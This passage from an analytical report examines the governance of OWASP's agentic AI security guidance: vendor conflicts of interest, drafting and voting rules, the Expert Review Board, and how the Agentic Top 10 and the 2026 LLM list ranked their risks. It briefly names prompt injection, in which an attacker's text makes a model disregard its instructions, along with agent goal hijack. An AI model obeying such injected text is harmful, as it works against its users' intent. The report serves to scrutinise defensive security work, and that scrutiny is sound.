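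The promise covers only what money can buy, so sponsors' employees can still help write the guidance, and some do. Palo Alto Networks and Pangea each had an employee among the 39 contributors. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's March 2026 announcement of new sponsors, the head of the AI security company NeuralTrust said it was proud to be "sponsors and contributors" to the Agentic Top 10. The chief architect of Straiker, another new sponsor, had also contributed to the list, and Straiker hosted the project's opening party at that month's RSA Conference.

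In the same announcement, the project noted that larger companies had bought five of its former sponsors, including Lakera and Pangea, and took this as a sign of how much its frameworks had shaped the AI security market. A simpler explanation is that big security companies wanted AI products and bought the startups that made them. Citing sponsors' commercial success as evidence of its own influence also makes the project seem a little less neutral.

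OWASP's *Conflict of Interest* (2024) applies to the whole foundation. Its summary requires everyone who takes part in OWASP activities to declare actual or perceived conflicts and step away from the related discussions and decisions. Read literally, this could exclude a security vendor's employee from discussing any risk their employer's product addresses, and few of the vendors' specialists could then take part.

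The detailed procedures are much narrower. They apply to directors, principal officers, employees and members of committees with powers delegated by the foundation's board, and they concern financial interests in organisations that do business with OWASP. A person with such an interest must disclose it to the board, answer questions and leave while the others decide whether a conflict exists. Only these people sign an annual statement. The policy was plainly written with contracts and the foundation's tax-exempt status in mind, and it has no workable procedure for a volunteer drafting an entry on a risk. The closest thing to a declaration is the employer printed next to a contributor's name, which can be wrong, as the December list shows.

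### The example of Zenity

Zenity, which sells a platform for monitoring and controlling AI agents, is more closely connected with the initiative than most vendors are. Two of its employees, Tamir Ishay Sharbat and Kayla Underkoffler, were core contributors to *Threats and Mitigations*. Underkoffler also led the entry on Agent Goal Hijack, the first risk in the Agentic Top 10. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, sat on the Top 10's Expert Review Board.

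More contributors have since joined Zenity. Chris Hughes was chief executive of Aquia when he reviewed the Top 10, and Zenity now lists him as its vice-president of security strategy. Lambros works there too. The multi-agent paper also lists Katz at Zenity, so either she has left Tenable or the paper has an error. At least two of the initiative's nine core team members and at least two of the eleven people on the January 2026 review board now work for Zenity.

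Zenity uses the connection in its marketing. Its *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, evidently written by Underkoffler, explains how to reduce each of the ten risks, several times with a feature of Zenity's platform. For goal hijack, it calls for "runtime intent analysis and guardrails". It also describes what security teams need and adds that this is "exactly the architecture Zenity built from day one". Zenity also offers a guide to reducing the ten risks with its platform. Zenity's *Inside the OWASP State of Agentic Security & Governance* advertises a question session about another of the project's reports with its authors. Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026), which announces the company's latest funding round, also mentions the company's contributions to OWASP's lists.

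None of this shows that Zenity's staff distorted the guidance. Many experts in agent security work for companies that sell it. Goal hijack also had a good claim to first place, regardless of who led the entry. Prompt injection, a closely related risk, was already first on the 2025 LLM list, and the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot had shown that the danger was real.

Competition between vendors also offers some protection. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* matches the same ten risks to the company's own product, Prisma AIRS. Two rivals can both use the list to sell their products, which suggests that it favours neither.

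However, competition cannot correct a bias that all the vendors share. Every company selling agent security benefits if readers think the risks are urgent and that they need to buy a product. The published advice gives some evidence against such a bias. Sotiropoulos's slides put narrow permissions and sandboxing ahead of detection, and a company can often restrict an agent's permissions without buying anything new.

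The review arrangements are a more definite problem, because Bargury helped review a list on which someone from his own company led an entry. He was one of eleven reviewers and may not have commented on that entry. Still, a reader who sees "expert review" will probably assume that the reviewers had no such tie to the authors. A rule against reviewing colleagues' work would be easy to follow.

Neutrality is hardest to maintain where the OWASP GenAI Security Project deals directly with products. It publishes a directory of AI security products, some of which come from companies that fund it or help write its guidance. In September 2026 it also announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, but did not name the donor. A standard for controlling agents can affect which products sell, so buyers have good reason to want to know where it came from.

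For the new edition of the LLM list, released at the same time, the project compared its contributors' ranking of risks with data from thousands of real incidents, which is a better way to deal with authors' interests than asking who employs them. Bargury praised this comparison and said the ranking and the data agreed most clearly on excessive agency, now third on the list. The first Agentic Top 10 used incidents mainly as examples, and its launch post named none for four of the ten entries. Its ranking therefore depends more on its writers' judgment, so their employers matter more.

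## How a document is drafted, reviewed and approved

The GenAI Security Project votes on each new initiative before work starts, but its rules do not require a vote on the documents the initiative later publishes. The initiative's lead and contributors mostly decide among themselves what a document should contain and when it is ready.

### From proposal to draft

A proposal for a new initiative in the OWASP GenAI Security Project must pass the core team's review and then a 72-hour vote. The review has a four-week target but can run longer if the proposal needs more research. Before the vote, the lead must present a roadmap with dates and show that enough contributors have committed to meeting them. The proposal passes with a simple majority of the core team and the project board. The Agentic Security Initiative probably predates these rules, so it may not have gone through every step.

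OWASP says each initiative typically takes four sprints, short periods of planned work borrowed from software development, to write, review and publish a document. Volunteers can join during any sprint. They request access to OWASP's Slack workspace, check the quarterly roadmap for current work, join the channel for that work and offer to help its lead. Contributors write in Google Docs, and some teams also use GitHub. The OWASP GenAI Security Project lists an hour-long Tuesday meeting for the Agentic Security Initiative at 9:30 a.m. Pacific time.

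A contribution can be fairly small. Joshua Beck, an application security architect, has worked on several of the project's documents on agents since April 2025. In *OWASP Agentic AI Security*, he describes his part in the AI Vulnerability Scoring System as "valuable suggestions and edits". The work is unpaid, but he says that feedback from more experienced people helps him improve his skills.

### Licences and credit

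By default, the project publishes its documents under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy, adapt and sell the material if they credit the project, link to the licence and mark their changes, but they must publish any adapted version under the same licence. A security company can therefore turn the Agentic Top 10 into a paid course, but it cannot stop a competitor from copying the adapted text. For code, the project prefers the BSD, MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which let a company sell a modified version without sharing its source.

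Contributors give permanent permission to use the text they add, and the project assumes that they own it. Not requiring signatures saves a lot of paperwork, but many contributors write about subjects close to their jobs, and an employer may own what an employee writes. A signed agreement would at least prompt people to check whether they own their text.

For software, a file called contributors.md replaces the list of names found in a document. People who reuse the work need to credit only the project and the document. The example credit in *Threats and Mitigations* gives the title of OWASP's red teaming guide instead of its own, evidently left over from a template.

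### How the project settles disagreements

The project makes most decisions by lazy consensus, which means a proposal passes without a vote if nobody objects within a set period of at least 72 hours. Any community member can make a proposal or object to one.

Suppose that on Monday morning a contributor proposes adding the sentence "Agents should never store passwords in long-term memory" to a guide. If nobody objects by Thursday morning, the sentence goes in. But on Tuesday another contributor objects that some agents need stored passwords to do their work, and suggests requiring encryption instead. The two discuss it on Slack and cannot agree, so the initiative lead tries to settle it. If that fails, the dispute goes to the core team, and then to the project board, which has the final say.

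This system lets a large group of volunteers work quickly, and a newcomer with a good objection can hold up a bad change. But silence counts as agreement, and someone who is busy for three days can miss a proposal. When a draft attracts thousands of comments, hardly anyone can follow them all, so in practice whoever sorts them has a great deal of influence over the text.

The appeal route is also not fully independent, because John Sotiropoulos has a place at all three levels and could take part in every stage of an appeal against his own decision. The governance rules do not require him to step aside. Other people on the core team and the board could outvote him, but an objector might reasonably expect at least one stage without him.

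Some questions require a vote, such as those affecting the project's strategy or legal standing. Only initiative leads, other core team members and the project board have binding votes. At a meeting, 51% of the group must be present, and a simple majority then decides. If the fifteen people on the leadership page are the whole electorate, eight must be present, and five votes can then pass a decision. The project board needs three members present, and two votes are then enough. An electronic vote is harder to win because it requires a majority of everyone entitled to vote.

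### The Expert Review Board

The rules define an Expert Review Board as a group of distinguished experts who can act as a "sounding board" or help validate an initiative's output. Its members do not have to be regular contributors, and the rules do not give them a vote or a veto.

The initiative's leaders named eleven members when they released the Agentic Top 10 in December 2025. The table gives their affiliations at the time.

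| Organisation | Members |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Pete Bryan, Dan Jones |
| Alan Turing Institute | Josh Collyer, Vasilios Mavroudis |
| NIST | Apostol Vassilev |
| Amazon Web Services | Matt Saner |
| Cisco | Hyrum Anderson |
| Oracle | Egor Pushkin |
| Zenity | Michael Bargury |
| Aquia | Chris Hughes |
| Institute for Ethical AI | Alejandro Saucedo |

The board's members are impressive, and several had no obvious stake in the result, but the project has tended to overstate their role. Sotiropoulos described the board as providing "additional oversight", which suggests it can stop or correct the work, but under the rules it can only advise.

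OWASP (2025) also claimed in its press release for the list that the board included "representatives" of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. None of the eleven appears to have worked for the Commission. OWASP probably meant Saucedo, whom *Threats and Mitigations* lists as one of the Commission's experts on technology policy. An expert adviser does not normally represent the body he advises, and there is no sign that Vassilev was giving NIST's official view either.

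Scott Clinton and Steve Wilson make the board's independence harder to judge. Both were running the parent project when they reviewed *Threats and Mitigations*. The other five reviewers were outsiders, and all five later joined the board for the Agentic Top 10. Clinton and Wilson were not on the December list, but by August 2026 the initiative's page included them in its expert group and omitted Hughes and Saner. Senior colleagues can be useful reviewers because they know the subject and can spot conflicts with other documents, but they share responsibility for the project's success, so they don't count as outside experts.

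### The making of the Agentic Top 10

Work on the list went public on 6 August 2025, according to OWASP's *Agentic Security Top 10 Global Kick-off Livestream*. Groups met in London, Athens, Tel Aviv and Las Vegas, where the Black Hat security conference was taking place, and joined a one-hour video call. The registration page showed 184 people as attending, and OWASP promised guests from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Oracle and Microsoft.

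It is unclear how much of a draft existed by then. The invitation was to a review of the "first public draft", but OWASP's *Agentic Security Top 10 Global Kickoff Presentation* describes an event to "begin to distil" *Threats and Mitigations* into a prioritised list. The leaders probably brought a rough list of candidates and expected it to change a good deal.

A public consultation followed. Sotiropoulos's slides show fourteen participants, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the insurance broker Marsh and the pest control company Rentokil. Users of AI made up a larger share of this group than they had when *Threats and Mitigations* was written. But at least five of the fourteen were already involved in other ways. Kainos and Tenable employed two of the list's leaders when it launched, and NIST, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each had someone on the Expert Review Board.

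The rules do not mention the contributors who led single entries, such as Kayla Underkoffler on goal hijack, so the leaders of the whole list presumably determined how much those contributors could decide alone.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the project received thousands of comments, which led to "countless improvements". The only comment they quote is from an unnamed national cybersecurity agency, which called the draft "another phenomenal document". Quoting a criticism and explaining what the writers changed in response would have been more useful.

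The project released the list on 9 December 2025, four months after the kick-off. A press release the next day claimed "more than a year of research, review and refinement". The project had announced the initiative slightly less than a year before, so the claim must include earlier work, and it does not describe how long the public had to comment.

The first risk is also named "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the press release but "Agent Goal Hijack" in the launch post, so people were probably working from different drafts close to the release.

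### How the ten risks got their order

The project presented the list as prioritised, but its launch post, press release and download page do not explain how it chose or ordered the ten risks. Sotiropoulos's slides mention an "evidence-driven refresh" that combines real incidents with expert views, but they do not describe how the two were weighed or whether contributors voted.

The treatment of supply-chain risk shows why this matters. In the December update of *Threats and Mitigations*, OWASP kept a passage saying it had not added a supply-chain threat because the LLM Top 10 already covered the subject. It planned more research on how agents make the problem worse. The Agentic Top 10, released at the same time, ranked supply-chain vulnerabilities fourth. There was a good case for including them, and the launch post cites a real exploit involving GitHub. But a reader cannot tell why OWASP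 changed its position or why it ranked the risk fourth.

The project was much more open about how it ranked risks in its next list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, which OWASP (2026) published in August. Earlier editions had relied on practitioners' judgment. ReversingLabs reported that this time the team also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built software to sort them by type of risk, and 6,639 had enough detail to use. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter.

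The OWASP GenAI Security Project confirmed the comparison with real incidents in its own announcement, but did not give the exact number.

In an invented example, risk A scores 9 out of 10 in the practitioners' vote and 1 in the incident data, while risk B scores 6 and 8. If the team took a simple weighted average, the weighting would put risk A ahead by 7 points to 6.5, even though risk B scores much higher in the incident data.

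In prompt injection, an attacker's text makes a model disregard its instructions. It ranked first again in 2026, although it would not have made the list on the number of incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. Misinformation appeared often in the incident record, but practitioners worried about it less.

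The explanation for prompt injection is plausible, but the same argument could protect almost any risk the experts ranked highly. If many incidents are taken to show that a risk is serious, and few incidents to show that people are defending against it, the data can never count against the vote. The project's leaders argued more convincingly that the data should get only a quarter of the weight because one unusual year of incidents should not overturn the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

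Readers of the LLM list can dispute the weight given to the data. Someone who thinks the data should count for half can estimate how that would affect the list. The Agentic Top 10 has no published ranking method that a reader could dispute if they thought cascading failures should come first instead of eighth.

The lack of data in the agentic list is excusable. Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time in three years that even the LLM project had enough incidents to affect its decisions. The agentic list came out eight months earlier and covered a newer technology, so an incident count might have been too small to mean much. Even so, the project could have published a vote, or simply a paragraph explaining that the leaders had used their own judgment.

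### What "peer-reviewed" means here

OWASP calls the Agentic Top 10 "globally peer-reviewed" on the download page, and Sotiropoulos's slides describe the initiative's process as "Open & Transparent Peer Review". Many readers will associate peer review with scientific journals, where an editor who did not write the paper sends it to a few specialists without close ties to the authors and can reject it on their advice. Most journals keep the reviews confidential.

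The initiative's reviewers are reasonably independent. Vassilev, Mavroudis and Collyer all worked for public research bodies, and most of the others had no obvious tie to the list's authors. But the initiative lead, who is responsible for the document, also chooses the experts who review it. Some academic journals invite authors to suggest reviewers, but an editor makes the choice.

The word "transparent" is harder to defend. People who took part in the drafting could see comments in the shared documents, but the project did not present the experts' reviews alongside the list. It did publish praise from five of the eleven board members, who gave endorsements for the press release. Anderson called the list a "thoroughly validated foundation", and Saner's endorsement described his employer, Amazon Web Services, as a contributor to the project. The experts may well have been tough on earlier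 drafts, and their praise may be sincere, but readers can't tell from it which problems they found or whether the authors fixed them.

The biggest difference from a journal is that the Expert Review Board cannot block a document under the rules. Its members would have more formal influence by objecting as ordinary members of the community, because an unresolved community objection must go to the core team and then to the project board. Even then, people who run the project would make the final decision, whereas a journal's editor has no need to publish any particular paper.

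The drafts were "peer-reviewed" only in the loose sense that knowledgeable people read and commented on them. "Reviewed by outside experts and open to public comment" would be a better description.

The initiative's method is also faster than a journal's, an advantage that Clinton values. After a year or two of academic review, the guidance would have come too late for many of the decisions it was meant to inform. Tal Skverer, head of research at the security company Astrix, praised the list's "remarkably quick turnaround". An open consultation also reaches people whom journals rarely ask, such as a bank's security staff, who can tell whether a recommended control would work in practice, something two or three academic reviewers might easily miss.

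Deciding whether tool misuse is worse than identity abuse is largely a matter of judgment, so it is sensible to ask a broad group of practitioners. Journal-style reviewers can check whether a claim follows from the evidence, but that would not have solved the ranking problem either.

Mistakes are also easier to correct. The initiative has updated *Threats and Mitigations* once, and its report on the state of agentic security had reached version 2.01 by August 2026. Other organisations test the work by using it. GoDaddy, for example, put the initiative's proposed naming service for agents into operation, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues. Use can be a harder test than review, but it comes only after people have started to rely on the guidance.

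The project could publish the experts' comments and the ranking method without losing any of these advantages. A short table of the main objections and the writers' responses would take perhaps a few days to prepare. The project already promises in its rules that "all major decisions are documented and shared publicly", and choosing and ranking the ten most serious risks of AI agents is surely a major decision.
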